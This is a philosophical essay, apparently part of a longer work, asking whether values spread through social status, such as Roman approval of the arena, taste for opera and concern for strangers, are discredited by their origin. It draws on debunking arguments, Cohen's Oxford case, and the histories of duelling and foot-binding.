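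Step 3 therefore doesn't follow from step 1 alone, because an approval can depend on status even if a society could not easily have lacked it. The argument also needs step 2, and the evidence for step 2 is much better for particular practices than for the general grounds behind them. Someone who wants to remove accidental values can't find them just by looking for the influence of status. That method would pick out respect for superiors, which most societies would probably develop again, and miss the Greeks' horror at eating the dead.

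## Is a value less trustworthy because status produced it?

Suppose a woman learns that she got her deference to judges, her love of opera and her horror at eating the dead from people she looked up to as a child. She could accept this and still wonder why it should change her mind. In step 4 of the argument, idealisation removes whatever is merely contingent, so that step requires a reason why the origin of her values should change her mind. A defender could look for that reason in a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.

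Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. *Causal premise:* X explains why a person believes something.
2. *Epistemic premise:* X is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth on that subject.
3. *Conclusion:* the person's belief is unjustified.

Flipping a coin is an off-track way to form a belief because the result doesn't depend on what is true. Someone who remembers that she formed a belief this way should drop it. Few causes of belief are that random. Kahane's more ordinary example is a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so even if he did the opposite.

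The same form of argument applies to status. A Roman thinks it is acceptable to kill slaves for entertainment. He thinks so because slaves have low status, and a person's status has nothing to do with whether it is acceptable to kill him. So the Roman's opinion is unjustified.

This would not prove the Roman wrong, but it would show that he had no good grounds for his view. Someone who opposed the games merely because a fashionable philosopher did would have no better grounds. The argument also applies only to beliefs. Enjoying sweets is neither true nor false, so it can't be debunked, but the belief that sweets are a worthy pleasure, or that poetry is a better one, could be.

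### When does the origin of a belief matter?

Some people have suggested that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Kahane uses this to illustrate the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from without looking at the reasons for it. Marx gave reasons for his claims about alienation, and a diagnosis can't refute them.

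Every belief has causes, and some causes are also good reasons. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. His memory caused the belief and also justifies it. So "you only think that because of X" is not a criticism until someone shows that X is a poor guide.

A debunking argument can avoid the fallacy because it concerns whether a particular person is justified in believing something, not whether anyone could be. It is most useful when the person can give no further reasons for the belief. Suppose a man says that poetry is better than cards because it exercises more of the mind. If he can't say why that makes it better, except that it seems so to him, it is fair to ask why it seems so. Kahane quotes the philosopher Roger Crisp, who thinks people should ask such questions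 about their own moral intuitions, including whether they hold one merely on the authority of society.

The man might answer with a general theory of value. This helps only if he has reasons to accept the theory other than the intuition in doubt. If he accepted Mill's account of higher pleasures chiefly because it agreed with his view of poetry, it can't support that view.

### How much does status explain?

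The causal premise requires the off-track cause to explain the belief so fully that nothing leading the person toward the truth also played a part. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity. That does not discredit relativity, because Einstein also had evidence for it.

Status often determines what people pay attention to, as Einstein's lack of musical talent did. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker from New Jersey, helped persuade many American Quakers to free their slaves. When he stayed with slave owners, he paid the slaves who had served him. His standing among Quakers must have made them listen to him when they would not have listened to a stranger. But once they were listening, they could think about his reasons and look at the people they owned.

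A person may also find good reasons for a belief after status has produced it. A student who begins by repeating his teacher's opinions may later test them and keep the ones that pass. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the wish to go on believing also shapes the supposed reasons. The two can feel the same to the student. One sign of rationalisation is that he changes his reasons whenever someone refutes them but keeps the same opinion.

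*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly argues that if there are good moral reasons, and people sometimes believe things because they recognise those reasons, a scientific explanation of morality that mentions only social and biological causes is incomplete. An explanation of a competent mathematician's beliefs, for example, should mention that she understood the proofs. A debunker can reply that mathematicians can show us their proofs, whereas people disagree about whether anyone recognises moral facts at all.

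Most experiments on status support the causal premise only in part. Suppose a juror recommends 20 years for killing a respected businessman but would have recommended 15 for killing a gangster. The victim's standing explains only the extra five years, so the debunking argument applies only to those. Kahane suggests that when an off-track influence explains only some of what people believe, they should lower their confidence in proportion.

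Historical versions of the premise are even weaker. Friedrich Nietzsche explained Judeo-Christian morality by status, tracing it to the resentment of the weak towards the strong. Kahane regards this and similar histories as sketchy speculation at best. But the debunker doesn't need every detail. It may be enough to show that the belief is significantly more likely to have come from a process that doesn't track the truth than from one that does.

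### Can prestige be a guide to moral truth?

The epistemic premise seems obvious when dominance produced the value. People praise a man they fear whether he is good or bad, so their praise isn't evidence that he is good. Prestige is harder to dismiss, because people give it for reasons, some of which may be good.

Prestige is a guide to which customs are good only if respected people are more likely to approve of good customs than bad ones. Suppose a newcomer to a town thinks a local custom is equally likely to be good or bad. If the town's most respected people approve of 80 per cent of good customs and 40 per cent of bad ones, their approval of this one should raise her confidence that it is good from one half to two thirds. If they approve of 80 per cent of both, she should stay at one half, however much everyone admires them.

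It also matters whether the respected people think for themselves. If ten of them judged the custom independently, with the same rates of approval, their agreement would make the odds more than 1,000 to 1 that it was good. If nine of them had copied the tenth, the odds would still be only 2 to 1. In a related remark about evolution, quoted by Kahane, Derek Parfit says that if we would all have had some attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no evidence that it is. A consensus that spread by prestige may be much weaker evidence than the number of people who share it suggests.

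Hunters tend to earn respect by getting things right. A hunter who keeps coming home without meat loses his admirers, so those who still have admirers are probably doing something well. But the village can't see which part of a hunter's method works, so a useless prayer can spread along with good arrows. To find out whether the prayer helps, somebody has to hunt without it.

Medicine shows how long people can go without making such comparisons. Respected doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. Anyone could see whether a patient lived, but that wasn't enough to show whether bleeding helped, because many patients would have recovered anyway and the doctor took the credit. In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a Paris physician, compared pneumonia patients bled early in the illness with others bled later. He concluded that bleeding did much less good than his colleagues believed.

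A moral belief would need a test comparable to the patient's recovery. One possible test is the success of the society that holds the belief. Kahane mentions Crisp's suggestion that people value accomplishment for its own sake only because early societies that did so fared better than others. But societies can also do well by robbing their neighbours, so success is a poor test of whether their values are right.

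Another candidate is admired people's willingness to sacrifice for their beliefs. Woolman's conduct cost him money and made his visits awkward, which is good evidence that he was sincere. The Chinese daughters who cut their own flesh to make broth were probably sincere too, but the broth didn't work.

The most promising candidate is the welfare of the people a practice affects. A realist who thinks their welfare matters can say that prestige is a fair guide when those same people award it. Neighbours who trade with a man every week soon find out whether he is honest, and they respect him less if he cheats them. Durkee and colleagues found that people gain standing chiefly by being useful to others, so prestige should be a reasonable guide to honesty, reliability and kindness among people who know one another.

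Status should be a much worse guide to how to treat people whose opinion nobody counts. The crowd at a Roman show could reward the sponsor with applause, but nobody asked the men who died what they thought. The epistemic premise is therefore strongest for cruelty to people of low status, because the low status that made the cruelty acceptable also kept the victims from lowering anyone else's standing.

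### Cohen's choice of university

The philosopher G. A. Cohen approached the problem through his own upbringing in a Communist family in Montreal. His lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction* begins by comparing that upbringing to a religious one. In both, people come to believe intensely in things that most outsiders consider false, and they feel strongly united with other believers.

Cohen's best-known example is much less emotional. In 1961 he chose to do graduate work at Oxford instead of Harvard. Students at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of how the world is. Students at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone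 to Oxford, and that having gone there was no reason to think the distinction sound.

Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, says Cohen was questioning whether people are rational to hold such beliefs, not whether the beliefs are true. Boot also cites Montaigne, who thought we should suspend judgement because human opinion varies and is influenced by upbringing. Cohen could not go that far. He admitted that if he kept his view he had to think of himself as lucky, and he saw that this was uncomfortable.

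The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person who has good reasons for a belief can be grateful for the luck of an upbringing that led her to it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden images that made them misread the data, but they don't say which half. You can't reason that pet therapy works and so you were lucky enough to see the ordinary video, because you would be using the belief in question to show that you had formed it properly.

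Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it relies on neither the belief nor the arguments for it. She thinks Cohen had such a reason. Setting aside his opinion of the distinction, he thought Harvard was as good a place to learn philosophy as Oxford. The two schools taught opposite answers to a question that, she assumes, has one right answer. One of them was therefore misleading its students, and it could easily have been Oxford. He could have worried less if he had known that Harvard's professors were spellbinding and Oxford's were dull, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely to believe whatever their teachers told them.

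White worried that a demand for independent support would lead to scepticism about nearly everything, since we can't check all our beliefs without relying on some of them. Vavova's principle avoids this because it applies only when there is positive evidence of error. A person who merely lacks independent proof that her upbringing was reliable doesn't have to give up what it taught her.

Her principle separates two cases that step 4 treats alike. If a woman learns that she would have loved fado instead of opera had she grown up in Lisbon, she has no evidence of a mistake, because both kinds of music can be good. If a magistrate learns that he fines labourers twice as much as gentlemen for the same offence, he does have evidence of a mistake, because he is wrong about at least one of the groups unless something else justifies the difference.

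### Is the trouble the cause or the disagreement?

White thought Cohen's discovery was worrying only because it revealed that intelligent people disagreed with Cohen. He considered a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it did, they would reject the distinction. White agreed that Cohen should still worry, but thought this worry was also about disagreement.

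Mogensen (2016) defends a similar view in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*. He argues that if learning about an accidental influence on a belief ever gives us reason to doubt it, that is because we learn something about disagreement. He acknowledges that some cases appear to involve no disagreement. Part of his answer, as Vavova reports it, is that disagreement is sometimes absent only for arbitrary reasons, and that the missing disagreement can still count. For example, if a king had executed everyone who opposed him, the survivors' agreement would not reassure us.

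Vavova thinks disagreement and suspicious causes are two different kinds of evidence that our beliefs may be wrong. When two people get different answers to a sum, it is usually because one of them made a mistake, and neither needs to suspect their upbringing. Conversely, we might discover that everyone shares the same bias. That would be a reason for doubt even if nobody had ever disagreed, and even if creatures without the bias would have been too different from us to have opinions on the matter.

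This makes her account the more convincing of the two, although people often find out that something is wrong through disagreement. If Cohen had never heard of Harvard, he would have had little reason to look into the effects of Oxford.

The dispute affects which evidence matters for values that come from status. If only disagreement makes a value doubtful, a value that every society shares is fairly safe, and surveys of many countries should reassure us. They should reassure us much less if a value's cause can make it doubtful by itself. Suppose everyone agreed with the double standard about virginity that Buss and colleagues found in their survey. That agreement would be poor evidence that the standard was fair if historians showed that it had spread because men taught it to women they had power over.

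In an earlier thesis, *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) argued that evolution can undermine our moral beliefs if they reflect our ancestry in the same arbitrary way as a whale's tail. The tail is horizontal because whales descend from four-legged land animals, although fish swim perfectly well with vertical tails. Mogensen rejected the more common argument that evolution undermines moral beliefs because natural selection did not favour true ones as such. On this view, someone who wants to debunk a status-dependent value should show that an equally workable society could have held a different value, not just that the value helped people gain standing.

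### What if there is no moral truth to track?

So far, the argument has assumed that there is a moral truth that people can miss. Kahane argues that debunking arguments depend on this assumption, and that philosophers who use them often overlook it. If people's deepest concerns are what make things valuable, there is no separate truth about value that those concerns could fail to match. Oddly, a woman might therefore have to give up her belief that poetry is better than cards merely because she had become a realist, and could take it back if she stopped being one.

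A subjectivist can therefore say that she acquired a value by accident and that it is still hers. She didn't choose her native language either, and it would be strange to stop speaking it because of that. A value's origin matters to her only if she objects to that origin. She might object because she hates being manipulated, or because she already believes that rank should make no difference. If Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, status also influences which origins people object to, so a woman whose friends all despise snobbery will be quicker to disown a snobbish taste.

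An idealising subjectivist has a little more to worry about, because she can be wrong about what her idealised self would value. She may be sure she would still care about opera after full reflection, when in fact she would lose interest once nobody was impressed. Her belief about her idealised values is therefore open to debunking in the usual way. She could try to check it, perhaps with the philosopher Richard Brandt's test of whether a desire survives repeated, vivid attention to the facts. But no such test can show whether idealisation *should* remove the influence of status.

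### Can a social accident create a real value?

In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) argues that values can depend on society without being relative to it. In his view, some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. Nobody could have written an excellent opera in ancient Egypt, because opera did not exist yet. With some exceptions, Raz thought that all other values also depend on social practices, at least indirectly.

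Raz's view differs from relativism because he thinks that a value, once it exists, applies everywhere, whether or not people accept it. It can also outlast the practice that created it. The theatre culture of ancient Athens disappeared long ago, but a reader today can still recognise what makes a Greek tragedy good, and she would be mistaken to think it worthless merely because her neighbours did.

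Raz's view applies particularly well to opera, because status played a large part in its origins. Some of the earliest operas were entertainments at Italian courts around 1600, where rulers wanted to impress their guests. Raz allows that people can sustain a value without understanding it, or while mistaking it for something worthless, if they believe what they are doing is worthwhile and act roughly as they would if they understood the value. A courtier who listened carefully only because he thought it honoured the duke might therefore have helped to sustain opera without seeing its real merits. He would have behaved much like someone who did see them, unlike a courtier who talked through the performance.

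But a practice isn't enough to make something good. Raz points out that the practices that create friendship also create betrayal, and that people can be wrong about which of their practices are worthwhile. The gladiatorial games had their own standards of skill and courage, but Raz can still call them evil. He thinks we should use all the concepts, information and arguments we have to decide which practices sustain something good. The debunker will reply that status may have shaped some of those too. Raz therefore answers the complaint that a value is a historical accident well, but only partly answers the complaint that we can't trust our judgement of it.

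The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could live with contingent values without finding a foundation for them. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000) he compared the history of liberal ideas, such as equality, with the history of science. Physicists who accept Einstein's theory can explain why it improved on Newton's in terms that Newton's followers could have accepted. Liberals can't do the same with defenders of the old hierarchies, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as a good argument. Williams thought liberals could still hold their convictions without ironic distance. He thought people feel obliged to keep that distance only if they still believe that history can't produce a proper conviction.

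Kahane names Williams as someone who could ignore debunking arguments because he rejected objectivism. But Williams thought origins can matter. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) he considered people at the bottom of a hierarchy who believe their position is just. He suggested asking whether they would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. If they believe it only because those in power taught them to, their acceptance does nothing to justify that power.

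Values that come from dominance are less likely to pass his test than those that come from prestige. A serf who learns that his lord paid the priest to preach obedience has an obvious reason to feel cheated. An apprentice who learns that she values careful work because she admired her master may be glad she admired the right person.

### The arena and the opera house

A realist has good grounds for distrusting Roman approval of the arena, although the grounds are better for some deaths than for others. A spectator who thought he was watching the execution of a murderer had a reason to approve that did not depend on the man's rank. He had no such reason when the victim was a slave whose owner had sold him to a gladiator school. His approval then depended much more on the slave's low standing, which was a result of capture or birth, not of anything the slave had done to deserve death. So the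 approval was unjustified to the extent that it rested on rank. To show that it was also mistaken, the realist has to add something else, most obviously what happened to the slave.

A subjectivist can't say that the spectator missed a moral truth, though she can still condemn the games by her own values. But the spectator, like Yudkowsky's Fred, has a reason to change his mind only if he already objects to the source of his approval.

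Learned pleasures involve two beliefs that we should judge separately. In the case of difficult music, one is that the music is worth hearing. A listener can test this by returning to the music over many years and noticing whether she still finds it rewarding when nobody is watching.

The other belief, that such music is better than cards or sunbathing, is harder to check, given the doubts about Mill's judges. Kahane mentions a similar worry from the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the experience machine. Many undergraduates don't find the thought experiment a convincing objection to hedonism, but few of them become philosophers, so the agreement among philosophers is less impressive than it seems. If people who prefer cards rarely become critics or professors of music, critics' agreement that Bach is better is less impressive for the same reason. A realist who loves Bach has no reason to stop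 listening, but she should be less confident that the card players are missing something better.

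## Would the same argument discredit kindness?

A Roman's approval of the arena is suspect because it depended on the low status of the people who died there. But a modern reader's horror at the arena may also depend on status, if she learned it from people who thought cruelty was vulgar. Critics therefore object that an argument that discredits his approval would also discredit her horror.

A monk called Gaunilo made this kind of objection to Anselm of Canterbury in the eleventh century. Anselm had argued that God must exist, because the greatest being anyone can conceive of would be less great if it existed only in the mind. Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. He didn't have to find the faulty step, because the conclusion about the island was obviously wrong. Anselm answered that his reasoning did not apply to islands. Someone accused of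 proving too much can usually deny that the two cases are alike, as Anselm did, or accept the embarrassing conclusion.

For the objection to work here, the critic first has to show that concern for strangers also comes in good part from status.

### When did cruelty become vulgar?

In sixteenth-century Paris, people celebrated Midsummer Day by burning a dozen or two live cats, sometimes with the king and his court looking on. The sociologist Norbert Elias described the custom in *The Civilizing Process* (1939) to show how much feelings about cruelty have changed. In his account, nobles who had once lived by fighting moved to royal courts, where their position depended on what others thought of them. They learned to control their tempers and to find coarse or bloody behaviour disgusting, and middle-class families copied their manners. Besides status, he also thought people became less violent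 because governments stopped them from using force.

The historian Keith Thomas found a similar link between kindness and social position in England. In *Man and the Natural World* (1983), he wrote that the new sympathy for animals appeared first among well-off townspeople, who knew animals mainly as pets, and educated country clergymen, whose feelings set them apart from their parishioners. Karen Halttunen, in a 1995 article on humanitarianism, described how eighteenth-century writers in Britain and America came to treat sympathy with suffering as the mark of a civilised person. Their readers extended this sympathy to slaves, criminals and the insane. They also bought many books with detailed descriptions of floggings, so some of them may have enjoyed reading about the cruelty they deplored.

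Fashion sometimes helped a good cause directly. In 1787 Josiah Wedgwood's pottery made a medallion of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson recalled that gentlemen had it set into their snuffboxes and ladies wore it in bracelets and hairpins. He was delighted that fashion, "which usually confines itself to worthless things", had for once promoted justice.

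The history makes it quite likely that many people would not have come to care about slaves or animals if their own circle had thought such feelings ridiculous, which is all the critic needs to show. It doesn't show that status created humane feeling from nothing. A townswoman who never has to drive a tired horse to market can easily pity it, whoever she hopes to impress. Refinement didn't reliably make people kind either, since many slave owners had excellent manners.

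### What ended duelling?

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that several moral reforms succeeded when people came to see an old practice as dishonourable. One of his examples is duelling, which churchmen and lawyers had condemned for centuries. Francis Bacon prosecuted duellists in 1614. Gentlemen still fought because a man who refused a challenge could lose his reputation, even among friends who thought duelling was stupid.

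In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea over an insult. Neither man was hurt, and cartoonists made fun of them. Duelling had also begun to spread down the social scale. In 1838 a former linen draper died in a duel on Wimbledon Common, and gentlemen found it hard to keep thinking of duels as a privilege of their rank when shopkeepers fought them too. In 1844 the army changed its rules to say that an officer could honourably apologise for an offence or accept an apology. Within about a decade, duelling had almost disappeared from Britain.

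On Appiah's account, snobbery helped to save lives by changing how much a man lost if he refused to duel. The case against duelling was already old and widely understood, so snobbery did not supply it. This matters for the critic's objection, because status can make a belief influential without being what justifies it.

### How did foot-binding begin and end?

Foot-binding is a harder case, because status was involved in both its rise and its fall. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Binding usually began between the ages of six and eight. An older woman, often the girl's mother, bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night, to make it about four inches long. The pain was severe for the first six to ten years. Some girls developed gangrene, and perhaps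 one in ten died.

A twelfth-century discussion traced footbinding to a favourite dancer of Li Yu, a tenth-century emperor and love poet. The first certain record is an eleventh-century poem praising a dancer in "the palace style". The custom spread from the palace to court circles, then to the rest of the upper class, and eventually to many of the poor. Higher-ranking women had smaller feet. As families competed, the binding became so severe that women could no longer dance, though dancers had supposedly started it. By 1835 it affected between 50 and 80 per cent of women, depending on the district. Footbinding fits the idea of a runaway process much better than flesh-cutting does.

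Mackie thinks the original purpose of footbinding was to control women. An emperor with thousands of consorts wanted to be sure their children were his, and women who could hardly walk were easier to guard. Families who hoped to place a daughter in the palace copied the practice to show that she would be faithful. As these women married upwards, families of the next rank down competed to replace them, and so on down the ranks. The evidence for this origin is weaker than the evidence for how the practice spread, though several Chinese writers said its purpose was to hobble women and keep them faithful.

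Once most men expected a wife to have bound feet, a family that hated the practice still could not safely abandon it on its own. The Manchu rulers of China banned foot-binding in 1665, but the ban failed completely despite severe penalties. Another edict in 1847 also failed, as did decades of criticism by liberal scholars.

To see why, let *x* be the share of families that leave their daughters' feet natural, and suppose, using invented numbers, that a daughter's prospects are worth 2*x* to a family that binds and 10*x* − 4 to a family that doesn't. If nobody else has stopped, binding is worth 0 and stopping is worth −4, so nobody stops. But if 40 per cent of families stop together, they each get 0, the same as when everyone was binding. Once more than half have stopped, stopping is worth more than binding, so the remaining families have a reason to stop too.

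Now suppose a campaign persuades people that binding is worse than they thought and natural feet are better, which takes 1 from the value of binding and adds 1 to the value of stopping. Both thresholds fall by half:

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Share that must stop together to be no worse off | 40% | 20% |
| Share beyond which everyone else follows | 50% | 25% |

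A group of 40 per cent that had already organised would now be large enough to bring in all the rest.

In 1874 missionaries in China founded a society for their converts, who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The missionaries took the idea from American pledges to give up alcohol. Western women started a society for the non-Christian elite in 1895, and a Chinese society, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members. The pledges were public because a family in a small group could still gain by breaking its word. Breaking a public promise damaged the family's honour, so the reformers were using one kind of status to oppose a practice that another kind had sustained.

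Campaigners against foot-binding also appealed to national pride. They told people that the rest of the world didn't bind women's feet and that China was losing face. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei complained to the emperor that nothing made foreigners laugh at the Chinese more than foot-binding. Big Think's *How to Change Society* reports that the practice then ended quickly in one rural area south of Beijing, where 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet but none born after 1919 did.

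The anthropologist Hill Gates gave the reformers less credit. Almost none of the people she surveyed remembered hearing propaganda against binding. Binding had been more common where girls did seated work, such as making cloth at home, and it declined as factories made cloth more cheaply. Mackie replied that the reformers could still have influenced villages indirectly. Gates's explanation seems better for poor villages, where a girl's labour mattered a great deal, while Mackie's seems better for the urban elite, who gave up binding early and could easily have afforded to continue.

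If we reject every value that status helped to spread, we must reject both the belief that girls should have bound feet and the belief that they shouldn't. But as with duelling, some people thought foot-binding was pointless long before they dared to give it up. Status gave them a reason to bind their daughters' feet and later a reason to stop, but it is less clear that status made them dislike seeing a child in pain.

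### Do philosophers compete for status too?

A reader of *Morality is Scary* commented that moral philosophers and effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers) also compete for status. In the reader's view, they just belong to a group that awards it differently. Wei Dai agreed that moral philosophers compete for status and said he had made the same point himself.

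A philosopher who reached her concern for strangers by argument also had something to gain from it, because her colleagues admire people who follow an argument to an uncomfortable conclusion. So reaching it by argument doesn't rule out the influence of status, even if she didn't pick it up from fashionable friends.

In a later discussion, Dai said his view made it surprising that anyone tried to be impartial, and that he had no good explanation for why they did. He suggested being more sceptical of people who say they are committed to doing the most good, even if they are sincere, because the commitment may not last once their group admires something else. One participant objected that this use of "status" could explain anything, since talking about status is taken as proof that it is real and not talking about it as proof of self-deception. Another thought people support impartial kindness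 for many reasons at once, including that they think it is right, it feels good and their circle approves.

The critic can use this history to turn the original argument against concern for strangers. Many people approve of that concern because people they admire do. Whether a group admires it depends partly on things unrelated to its moral worth, such as whether cruelty has come to seem vulgar, so a society could easily have lacked it. If idealisation should remove approval of the arena for that reason, it should also remove concern for strangers.

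Anyone who wants to drop approval of the arena and keep concern for strangers has to find a difference between them.

### Would kindness survive without admiration?

One reply is that humane values have support other than status. This assumes that we can tell what would remain of a value if nobody admired it, and that what remains is worth keeping.

There is some evidence that kindness doesn't depend entirely on social status. During the Second World War, thousands of people in occupied Europe hid Jews, including many they had never met, even though they had to keep it secret from their neighbours and risked death if anyone found out. Most people did nothing, largely out of fear, but concern for strangers did not disappear when it stopped earning public admiration. A sceptic could answer with Steven Byrnes's suggestion that people also seek the approval of an imagined audience. That is less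 plausible for very young children. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, nearly all the 18-month-olds helped a stranger at least once, for example by picking up a clothes peg he had dropped, although they got no reward. Such help requires little sacrifice, however, so the experiment doesn't show that people would make large sacrifices without seeking approval.

But the arena also had support apart from status. Some people enjoy watching violence, whoever the victim is, and a boy who torments frogs when he is alone isn't trying to impress anyone. So if "support" just means another cause, this reply doesn't distinguish the two values.

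It works better if "support" means a reason. Even if we stopped admiring refined people, a stranger's suffering would still be a reason to help him. The main reason left for the arena, once the slaves' low rank is set aside, is that the crowd enjoyed it. But this assumes that a stranger's suffering gives us a reason to act, which someone who cares only about his own clan denies.

### Did evolution leave impartiality alone?

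Philosophers have had a very similar dispute about evolution. Sharon Street argued that natural selection shaped our values regardless of whether they were true, so if moral realism is correct, we have little reason to trust them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) replied in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* by defending the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that each of us should count anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or harder to know about or bring about. Natural selection can explain why people favour themselves and their families, but it can't easily explain this principle, because people who acted on it would have spent their time and food on other people's children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think we discovered the principle through reason, which evolved because it helped our ancestors solve other problems.

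Kahane (2014) pointed out in *Evolution and Impartiality* that the principle doesn't tell us what is good for anybody. To use it, we need beliefs such as that pain is bad, and those are among the easiest to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouring one's family, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. We would then have to impartially promote some stranger kind of good, such as ascetic contemplation. If instead we may keep the belief about pain because it seems obviously true, people who find it obvious that they should favour their own children may keep that belief too.

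Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defended the belief that pain is bad. He suggested that animals may have hated pain from the start because it really is bad for them, and that evolution made use of this by making injuries hurt. He admitted that pain and the hatred of it could instead have evolved together, but he found this unlikely, because evolution could then have made us hate any feeling, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. This isn't very convincing, because any feeling we desperately wanted to stop would probably seem to deserve our hatred.

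Another difficulty is that pure egoism, the rival view that we have reason to pursue only our own good, escapes the evolutionary argument at least as well as pure impartiality does. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which borrows the earlier paper's title, notes that evolution should favour people who care about their relatives and somewhat more about themselves, not pure egoists.

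Even if evolution did not debunk impartial kindness, an explanation in terms of status still could. Natural selection tends to work against generosity to strangers that requires sacrifice, but competition for status can reward such generosity because of the sacrifice. Other debunking explanations are also possible. Cofnas (2020) devotes a chapter of *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* to how belief in the principle of impartial kindness could have arisen in a way that would debunk it.

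The belief that pain is bad, by contrast, is vulnerable to an evolutionary explanation but hardly at all to one based on status, because people don't need their social superiors to teach them that burns are unpleasant. Status mainly affects *whose* pain people care about. The dispute about the arena and kindness therefore depends on whom people would care about if status had no influence. If they would care about anyone they saw suffering, the Romans' contempt for slaves was a distortion, and concern for strangers is what remains without it. If they would care only about their families and friends, status added both the contempt and the concern. The toddlers' willingness to help a stranger slightly favours the first possibility, but it doesn't show that they would have cared about people they would never meet.

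### Does kindness keep reappearing?

Another reply is that humane values appear under many different status systems, so they can't be accidents of any one system. This reply works only if the values arose independently in each system and if values that keep reappearing are worth keeping.

Praise for kindness to outsiders has several apparently separate origins. The followers of Mozi in ancient China taught people to care for everyone impartially, early Buddhists taught goodwill towards all living things, and the parable of the Good Samaritan praises a man who helped a member of a hostile people. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also appealed to agreement among the great traditions. But Crisp thinks the agreement is exaggerated, because most of these traditions base duties on people's roles or on returning favours rather than on counting everyone equally. They also generally recommend some self-love,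 so an egoist could claim their support.

More recent agreement is less independent. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that liberal values have spread across so many societies because people are gradually discovering moral truths. He objected to the idea that a gene makes people liberal in rich societies and illiberal in poor ones, because he thought such a gene would bring no clear advantage and had not had enough time to spread. In a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, a character responds by asking which gene makes us take a plane when we are in a hurry and a bus when we want to save money. The point is that people can respond to their circumstances without a special gene for it. So prosperity could make people more liberal everywhere without anyone discovering anything. Western power could also have spread the same values, as it helped to spread natural feet.

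Recurrence across societies doesn't distinguish concern for strangers from approval of killing in the arena. The Aztecs killed captives before crowds, the English took their children to hangings, and white Americans posed for photographs at lynchings. Public killing of despised people has reappeared at least as reliably as concern for strangers. If we judged values by how often they recur, deference to superiors would rank above both.

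### Could the people affected accept it?

A more promising test is whether everyone affected by a value could accept it, whatever their rank. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) explains that a future king who doesn't know he will be king will agree with everyone else that oppression is bad.

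This test separates the two values. Someone who might turn out to be the slave facing a bear has a strong reason to reject the arena, and he loses only an afternoon's entertainment by doing so. He also has a strong reason to want people to care about strangers, since he might be a stranger dying of malaria. But the test does not support unlimited concern, because he might also turn out to be the donor, who could reasonably object to giving away everything he has.

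The test has to be what people would accept if they were well informed and free to refuse, so simply asking them what they accept isn't enough. Many women whose mothers had bound their feet went on to bind their own daughters' feet. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students cited by Mackie, 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men thought female genital cutting should be abolished, but 66 per cent of the women and half of the men planned to do it to their daughters. They had to consider their daughters' marriages, so their plans were poor evidence of what they could accept. People may also not know what they are missing. Some Sudanese women told an interviewer that urinating was "normal" for them, and she learned that this meant about fifteen minutes only when she asked how long it took. These conditions make the test harder to apply, and no version of it can cover the leopards,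 because they can't be asked.

The deeper problem is that the test assumes people's rank should not affect how much their objections count, which a Roman senator would deny. Slate Star Codex makes a similar point about the veil of ignorance, that in reality there is just a king who knows he is king and wants to go on oppressing people.

One answer to him is that everyone else has a reason to ignore his rank. *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) starts with bystanders who must decide whom to support in a dispute. If they all side with the person of higher status, they avoid fighting one another but make it easier for the powerful to exploit them. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that moral condemnation helps bystanders choose the same side. If they condemn an act whoever commits it, they can agree without leaving the powerful free to exploit them. This gives most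 people a selfish reason to want rules that ignore rank. It gives them less reason to protect slaves or foreigners, who could offer them little help in a dispute.

### What if neither value survives?

A more radical response is to accept the critic's conclusion and give up confidence in both values. This assumes that a history of competition for status is enough to discredit a value, however good it seems, so it doesn't separate concern for strangers from approval of the arena. Someone who takes this view can still hate cruelty and vote against it, but she can't say that the Romans were wrong and she is right.

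Crisp's recommendation is milder and rests instead on how much able philosophers disagree about ethics. He thinks each should suspend judgement about whose view is correct. Their own views will still seem true to them, but they should stop believing that their own impressions, rather than other people's, show how things are. People who do this can at least continue the discussion.

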